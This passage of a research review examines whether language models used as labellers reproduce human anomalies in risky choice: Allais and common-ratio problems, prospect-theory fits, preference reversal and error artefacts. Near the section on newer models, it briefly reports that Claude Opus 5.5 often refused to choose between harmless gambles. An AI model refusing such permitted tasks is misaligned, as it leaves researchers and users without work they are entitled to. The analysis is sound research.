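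No commercial model closely resembled people. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42, and the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational ones did. People's correlation with the expected-value maximiser was only 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having picked gambles to bring out human departures from the standard theory.

Conversational models were neither rational by this standard nor much like people. They were highly sensitive to the order of the options, to whether a problem involved gains or losses, and to the kind of explanation requested. People were less sensitive to order and to the gain or loss framing, and in this respect were closer to the reasoning models.

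Every commercial model moved away from expected-value maximisation when given payoff histories instead of stated odds. The change was large for the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models, and moderate for the commercial reasoning models. Many models came closer to expected-value choices with longer histories than with shorter ones, so the amount of text probably did not cause the change. Payoff histories require a model to estimate the odds first, and not all the models that calculate well from stated odds can do this.

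Asking for a mathematical explanation did not reliably bring choices closer to expected value either. Most conversational models came closest when they added a single sentence of explanation, and they were often further from it when the explanation was mathematical. However, the prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose before calculating anything. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the model calculates first.

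### What three pairs of gambles can establish

The study contains no matched Allais pairs, so nobody can calculate a shift in preference from its results. Pair 1 is the risky half of the 1979 common-consequence problem with the prizes divided by 25, but the version with a sure sum is missing. Pair 2 resembles the sure half of the common-ratio problem, but the version in which both options are risky is missing. The researchers avoided exact copies of classic problems to make it harder for the models to answer from memory.

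A model that maximised expected value in all three pairs would have a shift of zero on an Allais problem if it applied the same rule there. That prediction is reasonable, but other rules are also consistent with the same choices. Ge and colleagues fitted Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function to each model's answers, along with a value function and a measure of how consistently the model's choices matched its fitted valuations. When the odds were stated, the weighting parameter γ was between 0.81 and 0.84 for the three commercial reasoning models, close to the 0.79 fitted for people.

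Taken literally, GPT-5.1's fitted curves predict the human pattern in the common-ratio problem. Its value function makes $3,000 worth 0.78 times as much as $4,000. It would take the $3,000 when that is certain, because 0.78 is above w(0.8)/w(1), which is 0.74. It would take the $4,000 gamble when both options are risky, because 0.78 is below w(0.20)/w(0.25), which is 0.85. The curves fitted to the open reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think, with a γ of 1.16, predict the $4,000 option both times. Yet each set of curves fits its own model's answers almost perfectly. Both sets predict the option with the higher expected value in all three gain pairs, as would an undistorted curve, so those pairs can't be used to distinguish between the curves.

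The researchers warn against treating the fitted values as precise estimates. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a similar problem. Where a fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices, the paper reports some of its risk parameters but does not interpret them. Choices with almost no randomness show which option the language model prefers, but very little about how strongly it prefers it.

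The payoff histories give better support for the view that AI labellers remove the human pattern. When the commercial reasoning models chose from histories, their fitted γ was between 0.99 and 1.00, and their value functions were almost straight. The histories contain many different frequencies, which plausibly makes the curves easier to estimate. The models appear to treat frequencies almost linearly, but this may not carry over to Allais problems, which state their odds directly.

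### Mathematical training as a possible cause

Open models allow closer comparisons because their developers release several versions within the same family. Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions from Alibaba's Qwen family and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo family. The table shows each model's fitted consistency with stated odds, on a scale capped at 1,000. A score near zero means that the model chooses almost at random, while at high scores even a small difference in value between the options decides the choice.

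| Model | Type | Consistency for gains | Consistency for losses | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 403 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 0.81 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Conversational | 215 | 121 | 0.81 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.16 |

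The reasoning version is much more consistent in every model family. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two types. Itzhak and colleagues found that tuning older models on instructions and human feedback strengthened the certainty effect, so different kinds of tuning may have opposite effects on a model.

Olmo-3-7B-Think's developers first fine-tune it on worked examples, then train it on preferences between answers, and finally use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The version trained only on the worked examples already had a consistency of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. The two later stages did not systematically change choices with stated odds. For these gambles, at least, learning from worked reasoning seems to matter more than reinforcement learning.

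The Olmo comparison also complicates the explanation, because mathematical training was not enough to keep the conversational version close to expected value. The developers built this version on the first stage of the reasoning version, so it had received the same worked examples, but further tuning for conversation lowered its consistency to 309 for gains and 130 for losses. Mathematical training may matter mainly because it leads a model to calculate before answering, a habit that conversational tuning can weaken. If so, a developer who uses a reasoning model as a labeller but asks for an immediate verdict might lose the effect.

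### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without visible reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning within a single model. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparks of Rationality*, as part of a broader study of rational choice. They had models choose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of a prize. The gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum, and the prompt did not tell the model what to aim for.

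With reasoning on, the small open model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's expected value roughly matched the sure sum. Models without reasoning often responded only weakly to the difference in expected value. A person with the median preferences of Tversky and Kahneman's students would value a 70% chance of $100 at about $49, and would refuse every gamble with this probability in the experiment, even those whose expected value was 15% above the sure sum. Qwen3-4B's reasoning therefore removed a strong human preference for the sure option, even without an instruction to maximise money.

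The researchers also estimated Qwen3-4B's weighting curve from the sure sums it treated as equal to various gambles. With reasoning on, both the weighting curve and the value function were close to straight lines. This is the study's most direct evidence against a certainty effect, because a model cannot produce the switch in an Allais problem if both are straight. The result comes from one small model in a neutral setting, and emotional personas changed the curves considerably.

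Reasoning did not remove every human anomaly. Qwen3-4B still strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds, as GPT-4 did in the Ellsberg problem. In most of the models tested, this preference was far stronger than it typically is in people.

### What the axiom tests measured

Tak and colleagues also tested four axioms of expected utility directly, including independence. To test independence, they asked a model to choose between two lotteries, then mixed both with a third lottery and asked again. They scored how often the preference stayed the same. Models with reasoning complied with the axioms more consistently than models without it. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) summarises the results as widespread violations that fall substantially when models use more reasoning tokens, the units of text in which they work through a problem.

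But the independence items are much easier than Allais problems. In the published example, option A gives $30 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise, while option B gives $20 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise. Option A pays at least as much in every case, so it is the better choice for anyone who likes money, however they weigh probabilities. An Allais problem works because the larger prize is less likely, and this example has no such conflict.

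The prompt also tells the model to "maximize your monetary gain". The researchers included this instruction because the test needs a clear initial ranking of the lotteries. A violation is therefore a sign that the model failed to follow the instruction or misread the options, and gives little evidence about its preferences. A model could score highly on this test and still show the human pattern in an Allais problem, where no such instruction applies.

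The continuity test includes a sure option, but it can't detect a certainty effect either. A model chooses between $20 for sure and a gamble on $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The model passes if it switches to the gamble once and stays with it, whether it switches at 50%, where the expected values are equal, or not until 80%.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that, of six axioms, its models followed independence of irrelevant alternatives least well. This can be confused with the independence axiom, but it concerns whether adding another option changes how a model chooses between the existing ones. Violating it doesn't imply a certainty effect, and the same models followed a basic rule of choice under risk by preferring options that were better in every respect.

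### Evidence from newer models

Of the studies in this section, only Nobandegani and colleagues' study used matched Allais problems, and it tested a model from 2023. The closest evidence on newer models concerns a different anomaly, preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It used 28 pairs of gambles, three prompt formats and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, totalling 25,920 calls including checks.

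The models tended to choose the safer gamble but to price the riskier one higher. The post illustrates this with two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. It describes their expected values as equal, but they are $240 and $280. A model that maximised expected value would call the $1,400 lead first and price it higher.

Preference reversal counts against the idea that capable models apply one expected-value rule to every question about risk, though it does not in itself violate the independence axiom and can occur without a sure option. A labeller that compares two answers might behave differently from one that scores each answer, even when the underlying gambles are the same.

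### Removing the anomaly and removing risk aversion

A consistently cautious chooser has a shift of zero, just as an expected-value maximiser does. When the models in this section removed the human pattern, they mostly did so by moving towards expected value. They therefore lost ordinary caution, which is compatible with expected utility theory, along with the inconsistency that violates it.

Ge and colleagues' measure of rationality can't separate a stable dislike of risk from inconsistency or a certainty effect, because any of these can lower the correlation with its risk-neutral benchmark. In their gain pairs, a consistent chooser with square-root utility would take a 34% chance of 96, the sure 3,500 and a 20% chance of 4. The benchmark, which maximises expected value, matches only the last of these choices.

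The St Petersburg game shows how far expected value can depart from sensible caution. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every extra toss. The chance of winning $2 is 1/2, the chance of winning $4 is 1/4, and so on, so each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite, and an expected-value maximiser should pay any price to play. A person with square-root utility would value the game at about $5.83. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the game to test whether language models that make modest, human-looking bids also evaluate risk coherently when its structure changes.

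The harm can be large in ordinary advice too. Suppose a user with $20,000 in savings can accept a settlement or go to court for a 50% chance of $200,000, with no legal costs. The lawsuit has an expected value of $100,000, so an expected-value labeller would favour recommending court whenever the settlement is below that amount. If the user's utility is the logarithm of their total wealth, a common assumption in economics, they should accept any settlement above about $46,000. For every offer between these two amounts, the labeller would consistently reward advice that makes this user worse off by their own preferences.

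With small stakes, the two rules almost agree. The same user would value a 50% chance of $200 at about $99.75, only 25 cents below its expected value. Choices between gambles for a few dollars are therefore a poor test of whether a model allows for reasonable caution. Larger stakes are more informative, but *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) points out that someone may take a sure thing either because they dislike risk or because they have little use for a large amount. The paper treats maximising the expected amount as especially strong evidence of indifference to risk, as long as extra units of the good are not worth more than earlier ones. It also cautions that answers to lottery questions may not predict how a model behaves in other settings.

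## The view that AI labellers have a pattern of their own

A model can violate expected utility theory without following the human pattern. According to the third view, this is common, so neither "human-like" nor "rational" describes the models. To support this view, the violations must recur from one problem to the next and differ from people's, because a model that answered at random would also violate the theory. The evidence consists of choices between gambles or portfolios, along with prices and ratings. None of the researchers cited in this section collected preference labels or trained a reward model.

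### A reversed Allais result

The most direct evidence comes from *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, a 2023 workshop paper on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In an Allais test, the model violated the independence axiom in the opposite direction to people, choosing the safer option less often when its payoff was certain than when both options were risky.

A weighting curve with the opposite shape to the human one could produce this result. Suppose $3,000 is worth 0.78 times as much as $4,000 to a chooser, as it is to Tversky and Kahneman's median student, but the chooser's γ is 1.5 instead of 0.61. An 80% chance then has a weight of 0.83, which exceeds 0.78, so the chooser gambles on the $4,000 instead of taking the sure $3,000. When the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, the threshold w(0.20)/w(0.25) is 0.70, which is below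 0.78, so the same chooser takes the safer option.

But text-davinci-003 is the model that Itzhak and colleagues call DaVinci-003, which had a certainty score of 0.67. The same model therefore amplified the human pattern in one study and reversed it in another. Itzhak and colleagues' result is more broadly based, since they averaged over 840 prompts. The workshop paper's abstract gives only the direction of the violation, so the shift could be −0.05 or −1, and random error can produce a small negative shift. Together, the results suggest that the direction depended on the test, and they are weak evidence that the model had a settled preference of its own.

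### Where prospect theory fails to fit

If models have their own pattern, formulas designed for people should describe their choices badly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, using seven models and 35 pairs of gambles, most of them very similar to ones in Jia and colleagues' lists. Wang and colleagues asked about each pair separately, 256 times, instead of asking for a switching row.

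They then fitted three numbers to each model's choices: the exponent of the value function, the weighting parameter γ and the degree of loss aversion. They called a fit unreliable if its average error, the gap between the predicted and actual share of choices, exceeded 0.20. They also required a McFadden's R² of at least 0.10, which measures how much better the fitted theory predicts the choices than a coin toss would. The table also shows the weight that each γ implies for a 10% chance.

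| Chooser | γ | Weight of a 10% chance | Average error | R² | Reliable fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample | 0.69 | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.89 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.21 | Yes |
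| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |

Prospect theory's predictions missed Llama-3.1-8B's choice shares by 33 percentage points on average and Qwen2.5-14B's by 26. With 256 repetitions, sampling error in a share is only about three points, so these models departed from the theory systematically. They did not follow a standard form of expected utility either. Expected utility with a power utility function is the special case of the fitted theory in which γ and loss aversion both equal 1, so it cannot assign a higher probability to the models' choices than the full theory does.

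However, the failure may come from another part of the fit. Wang and colleagues assumed that the probability of choosing an option is a logistic function of the difference in value, with no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses. A low value exponent represents caution, but it also shrinks the differences in value, so without that parameter the formula predicts nearly random choices. It therefore cannot describe a model that is both very cautious and very consistent. Ge and colleagues' fits did include a separate measure of consistency. The prompts also showed each model some of its own earlier choices, which it may have copied.

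A model can have a reliable fit without being human-like. On the fitted curves, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-Mini gave almost no weight to a 10% chance, which people overweight. These two estimates need some caution, because the models' loss-aversion values (0.01 and 4) appear to be at the limits of the range the researchers searched.

The fitted curves also imply choices in the common-ratio problem, although the experiment included no sure sums. Among the five reliable fits, only Mistral-7B's implies the human switch from the sure $3,000 to the $4,000 gamble when both probabilities are reduced by the same factor. The other four imply the safer option in both choices, which is compatible with expected utility, and none implies the reverse of the human pattern.

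Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more as prospect theory predicts, but their table gives this limited support because Qwen2.5-14B failed the test while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B passed. They also turned off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash not to calculate expected values, so the results are more relevant to a labeller that answers immediately than to one that calculates first.

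### Chances described in words

Labellers usually read answers that call an outcome "likely" or "possible" without giving a percentage. To find the percentage each model treated as equivalent to such a word, Wang and colleagues had it choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a "likely" or "possible" win of the same amount. They used the stated chance at which the model switched. In the human estimates used for comparison, "possible" means about 60%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-Mini chose even a 5% chance over a "possible" win.

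The researchers take the switching point to show how the model interprets the phrase. But a tendency to avoid unknown odds would also lower the switching point, and earlier experiments found that tendency in many models. The switching point therefore probably reflects both the model's interpretation and how strongly it avoids unknown odds.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages in the original gambles with phrases and fitted the curves again, using each model's own values for the phrases. With phrases in both options, γ rose from 0.58 to 1.33 for Mistral-7B, crossing from the human side of 1 to the opposite side. For Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.66, close to the human value. The phrases matched the original odds only loosely, so the models faced somewhat different gambles. Even so, a weighting curve estimated from percentages may be of little use for predicting how a labeller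 weighs risks described in words.

### A map of one model's preferences

Fitting a formula assumes that the formula is roughly right. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, avoided that assumption by mapping the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100. The three probabilities add up to 1, so any two of them determine the gamble, and every possible gamble can be plotted as a point in a triangle.

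Gemma chose between two gambles, the researchers kept the winner, and a random new gamble replaced the loser. They repeated this for 3,000 choices without showing the model its earlier answers. Gambles that the model likes survive longer, so the time spent in each part of the triangle gives a map of its preferences. The method assumes that the model picks a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

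π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π is the height of the map. If a gamble's score is the logarithm of its height, this is the Bradley-Terry rule. The map is therefore a picture of the scores that a reward model would ideally learn if developers used these choices as labels.

Expected utility theory makes a firm prediction about the map. With u($0) = 0, u($100) = 1 and u($50) = m, a gamble's expected utility is

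p(100) + m × p(50)

Gambles with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and these lines are parallel because m is the same everywhere. If m is 2/3, a chooser will always give up ten percentage points of the chance of $100 for fifteen more of the chance of $50. An Allais problem tests whether this rate of exchange is the same in two parts of the triangle. Under cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, the lines bend and fan out.

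Zhu and colleagues found that neither theory matched the shape of Gemma's map, but they compared the maps by eye and gave no measure of fit. They drew cumulative prospect theory with a single set of parameters (γ was 0.52), so other parameters might fit better. Expected utility is less flexible, because its lines are straight and parallel whatever the utilities are. However, smoothing a map made from 3,000 noisy choices can bend straight lines. The method would also produce a map for a model whose preferences were inconsistent.

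Zhu and colleagues used the map to find a direction in Gemma's internal activity that corresponds to liking a gamble. Pushing the activity along this direction made the model take more risks in four other choices, including one between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and pushing it the other way made the model more cautious. This suggests that the map captures Gemma's general attitude to risk, but it doesn't show that the map's unusual shape is accurate.

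### A good fit with little loss aversion

More recent models have produced better fits. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, nine tuned models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, for sums between £0.20 and £12. Versions of prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine and predicted between 73% and 95% of choices. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model whose choices no candidate formula fitted well. It took the gamble 32% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 23% when it had the lower.

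These fits are some evidence that prospect theory can be a suitable tool for language models, but they don't show that the models choose as people do. The models' loss-aversion values ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below both the usual human estimate of about 2.25 and the 1.96 from a recent meta-analysis. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Part of prospect theory's advantage came from ties in expected value, where most models preferred the sure amount. Typical human subjects choose very differently from someone who follows expected value and takes the sure amount in a tie.

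The fits also don't show whether the models have a certainty effect. Every gamble had even odds, so the data can't show how the models weigh small or large probabilities. Detecting an inverted-S weighting curve would require gambles at several different probabilities.

### Stable rankings with unstable strength

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests models' consistency by asking them to choose from menus of portfolios. A menu might offer a 5% expected return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%, and the model answers with a single letter. All twelve models were risk-averse, giving up some expected return to avoid risk even though the menu stated each expected return and maximising it required no calculation.

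Before choosing a letter, a language model computes an internal score for it, called a logit. The gap between two logits determines the odds of choosing one letter over the other:

P(A) / P(B) = e^((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For open models, the researchers could read the logits, so they measured the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

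The models ranked portfolios consistently, in that a model that preferred A to B and B to C did not prefer C to A, and they responded smoothly to small changes in risk and return. They did worse when only irrelevant details changed. Moving a portfolio to another position could change the value a model gave it. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. The order of preference usually stayed the same, and changed only when the model was close to indifferent.

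In a labeller, this kind of instability would affect soft labels more than hard ones. Suppose a change of position cuts the gap between two answers from 2 to 1, at a temperature of 1. The probability of the preferred answer falls from 88% to 73%, which changes the soft label but not the hard one. If the gap starts at 0.3, a drop of 0.5 reverses the hard label too.

This departs from rational choice, but it is not clearly unique to AI, because people also change their choices when someone adds an inferior option. It also does not violate the independence axiom.

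Some results suggest that language models choose more consistently than people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT budgets to spend in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its decisions were more consistent with maximising a utility function than those of human subjects. Choices pass this test if any utility function explains them, even one that isn't linear in probabilities, so a chooser could pass it and still violate independence.

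### Paying more for a worse game

A model might also alternate between imitating people and calculating, rather than follow a single rule of its own. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* provides evidence of this. It asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite. At a temperature of 0.7, the median bid was $10, close to what people offer.

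The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. At the same temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure. The limited game never pays more than the original, and it pays less after a long enough run of tails, so a bidder who prefers more money to less should not offer more for it. Yet at least 14 models had bid $10 or less for the original, so even if both exceptions were among them, at least 12 models must have offered more for the limited game.

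Expected utility and prospect theory both rule this out, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. The models plausibly gave a reasonable-sounding sum when the calculation had no finite answer, and calculated when it had one. The result concerns a more basic principle than independence and comes from asking the models for prices, but it shows how a model could look human on one problem and rational on a close variant without consistently being either.

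### Newer models and even odds

Much of the evidence for a separate pattern comes from small or older models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* traces the change across generations of OpenAI models using one choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The paper treats 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's expected value is 10. This is probably because a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie will switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10.

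The value changed less regularly among smaller models. It was 7.23 for the mini version of GPT-4, 10.02 for GPT-4.1 mini, and still only 7.06 for GPT-5.4 nano. By GPT-5.6, models of every size were within half a token of risk neutrality.

The researchers also gave four frontier models 37 rewordings of the problem and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. After they excluded the most extreme fifth of the results, the values for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed. Claude Opus 5's values differed by up to 0.9 tokens, and by about 1.5 depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's stability scores measure spread, so a higher score means less stability, although the text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four. Opus 5 was also more risk-averse, and its choices depended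 more on the subject. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

These results favour the view that human anomalies disappear in capable models, at least in most model families, and they fit the split between reasoning and conversational models. They weaken the case for a separate pattern in frontier models but do not settle it, because all the gambles had even odds, and a model that is exactly risk-neutral at 50% can still give a 1% chance too much or too little weight.

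### Choosing one option and pricing another higher

Frontier models are also less consistent when the form of the question changes. In the preference-reversal experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other recent models each chose between two gambles and, in separate calls, named a selling price for each gamble. The experiment measured how often a model chose one gamble but set a higher price on the other.

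The inconsistency rate is the probability that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices favour different gambles. If c is the share of choices for the safer gamble and v is the probability that the safer gamble has the higher price, the rate is

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. The rate at which choice and price disagree is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Some of this could be noise, because the two answers come from separate calls. But however the answers are paired, at least 45% of the pairs must disagree, because that is the gap between the two shares.

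With the main prompt, the models' choices contradicted their prices in an average of 48.4% of pairings at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Noise does not explain most of this inconsistency, because the part that noise cannot account for fell only from 34.2% to 27.1%. The models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of pairings at the lowest settings and 25.4% at the highest. They chose the riskier gamble but priced the safer one higher in 9.5% and 5.3%. The models rarely contradicted themselves in eight further pairs where one gamble was plainly better.

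People reverse their preferences in the same direction, so the result supports the inheritance view more than the view that models have a pattern of their own. One possible explanation, which also applies to people, is that making a choice draws attention to the probability of winning, while being asked for a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

Zhu and colleagues found a related difference in Gemma. They mapped the same triangle a second time by asking how much the model would pay for each gamble, and this map was much coarser than the one from choices. The directions in the model's internal activity that best matched the two maps correlated at −0.63 in the first layer and 0.64 in layer 41. Choices and prices were therefore related near the model's output, but they did not measure the same thing.

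The difference matters for labelling because developers can ask a labeller to compare two answers or to score each one separately. If the pattern in this experiment also holds for answers, labellers would favour advice with a likely, modest benefit when comparing, and advice with a less likely but larger benefit when scoring separately. The two procedures could then produce opposite labels for the same pair.

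The direction of the effect may depend on the scale, though. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various amounts. In the curves fitted to their ratings, a £10 gain was only about one and a half times as good as a £1 gain when they rated each amount in a separate prompt, but between seven and ten times as good when they rated all the amounts together. Rating feelings separately therefore shrank the advantage of a large prize, whereas separate prices increased it. A quality score for an answer is neither a feeling nor a price, so these experiments do not show which answer separate scoring would favour.

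## Whether the tests measure preferences or artefacts

A shift towards the sure option is measured as a difference between two percentages, and random error can create that difference even when the chooser never breaks the independence axiom. Economists raised this problem about experiments on people, and it has cast doubt on the human common-ratio effect itself. Tests of language models have the same problem, as well as faults of their own. The evidence in this section covers choosing between gambles and pricing them, but not preference labels or reward models.

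### How random error imitates a violation

Suppose a chooser follows expected utility theory but sometimes picks the worse option by mistake, more often when the two options are close in value. In the common-ratio problem with a sure sum, the safer option's advantage in expected utility is

D = u(3,000) − 0.8 × u(4,000)

Dividing both probabilities of winning by four also divides this advantage by four. If the errors stay the same size, the choice between two risky options is harder, and the share choosing the safer one moves towards 50%. A logistic choice rule, the same formula as in the Bradley-Terry model, gives exact numbers:

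P(safer option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/s))

Here s is the size of the errors. If D/s is 2 when the safer option is certain, the chooser takes that option 88% of the time. When both options are risky, D/s falls to 0.5 and the share falls by 26 percentage points to 62%, although the chooser ranks the options the same way both times. If D/s starts at −2 instead, the share rises from 12% to 38%, which looks like a reversed anomaly. This could explain why text-davinci-003 reversed the Allais pattern, if the test was a common-ratio problem and the model leaned towards the gamble.

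With these probabilities and this rule, error can't give a single chooser a shift above about 0.27. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a group can have a larger one. The appendix to a 2022 version of the paper describes a group in which half the people always prefer the safer option and half always prefer the riskier one. Those who prefer the safer option always choose it when it is certain, but choose at random when both options are risky. Those who prefer the riskier option choose at random when the safer one is certain, but always choose the riskier one when both are risky. The safer option therefore gets 75% of choices when it is certain and 25% when both options are risky. This shift of 0.5 is the largest that error can produce if everyone picks their preferred option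 at least half the time.

The 1979 common-ratio result, with shares of 80% and 35%, is just inside that limit. It is outside a tighter limit that applies if everyone makes more mistakes when both options are risky, because the second share must then be at least half the first, or 40%. The 1979 common-consequence result, with shares of 82% and 17%, exceeds even the looser limit, which applies there too because an expected-utility chooser also prefers the same side in both choices. DaVinci-003's certainty score of 0.67 is also above 0.5, but random error could produce the lower scores of the other tuned models.

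Another advantage of common-consequence problems is that changing the shared outcome doesn't change the difference in expected utility between the options, so errors of equal size produce no shift in choice rates. A test of a language model that uses only common-ratio problems lacks this protection.

Some kinds of error do not bias the test. Suppose a chooser's taste for risk varies between occasions, but each choice maximises expected utility given the taste at the time. Dividing the probabilities by four never changes which option is better for a given taste, so the two shares remain equal. A reasoning model might behave like this if it were cautious in some runs and bold in others, but calculated correctly each time.

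### The stricter test and paired valuations

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) recommend a test in which random error is less likely to produce a false violation. They count a violation only if more than half of the answers favour the safer option when it is certain and fewer than half do when both options are risky. In the worked example, the shares of 88% and 62% are both above 50%, so the test correctly shows no violation. Dividing D by four can bring it closer to zero but can't change its sign. The test therefore remains valid under any error that leaves the chooser picking the better option more than half the time.

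A reversal in the majority choice is weaker evidence that preferences violate independence when the choices come from a group. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option, choosing it every time when it is certain and half the time when both options are risky. The remaining third always take the gamble. The safer option's share falls from 67% to 33%, so the majority flips even though nobody's preferences violate independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss this case but still treat the majority choice as the group's preference, a convention that critics need not accept. Repeated answers from one language model to one prompt mostly avoid this problem because they come from a single chooser, but pooling answers across models or wordings brings it back.

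The stricter test, which compares majority choices, detects strong effects well but also misses weak ones. A chooser whose share falls from 90% to 60% passes it, whatever the cause. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a noisy chooser with prospect-theory preferences who made 100 choices in each problem. The majority test rejected expected utility in 9,727 of 10,000 simulations. A criterion that accepted any pair of shares within the looser limit on error rejected it in only three.

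McGranaghan and colleagues ask for valuations instead. Participants state what sum for certain would be as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what sum with a 25% chance would be as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected-utility chooser names the same sum both times, while someone with the common-ratio pattern names a higher sum in the second question. Mistakes raise some answers and lower others, and under certain assumptions they cancel out. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic preference of the common-ratio kind. The same participants also made paired choices, and the researchers showed that error could produce the common-ratio effect in those choices among people whose valuations did not show it.

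However, the errors may not cancel. Suppose a chooser with square-root utility values an 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,560, and random error raises or lowers the utility of the gamble by 5 points with equal probability. Because utility is curved, the upward errors add more dollars than the downward ones remove, and the average stated sum is $2,585. In the question with a 25% chance, the same error counts four times as much and the average is $2,960, so error alone makes the chooser appear to have the common-ratio pattern.

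McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also count how many people name a higher sum in the second question, which should be half of them. Curved utility doesn't affect that count, but the relationship between the errors in the two answers does. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that an expected-utility chooser could produce any proportion if those errors were suitably correlated, but they don't show that people's errors are correlated in this way. When people dislike risk, the bias in the averages makes the effect easier to find, so it can't easily explain why the 900 participants didn't show it. Recent language models often choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other, so their valuations may be a poor guide to how they compare two options.

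### How reliable the human effect is

According to Echenique and Tserenjigmid, a recent review found results consistent with the common-ratio effect in 78% of 143 studies. The review, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2023), covers 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. It reports the effect in only 59% of the designs, using a statistical test of whether violations in the usual direction outnumber those in the opposite direction. It found no effect in 30% and a reversed effect in 10%. The 78% figure seems to include every design in which the safer option's share was larger when it was certain, however small the difference.

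Random error could account for many of those differences, so the 78% is weak evidence about preferences. The majority choice flipped in the usual direction in 41% of the designs and in the opposite direction in 7%. Error alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of about six to one, although researchers mostly chose amounts they expected to produce the effect. In the 2024 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues, which covered a wider range of amounts, the majority flipped in each direction about 10% of the time.

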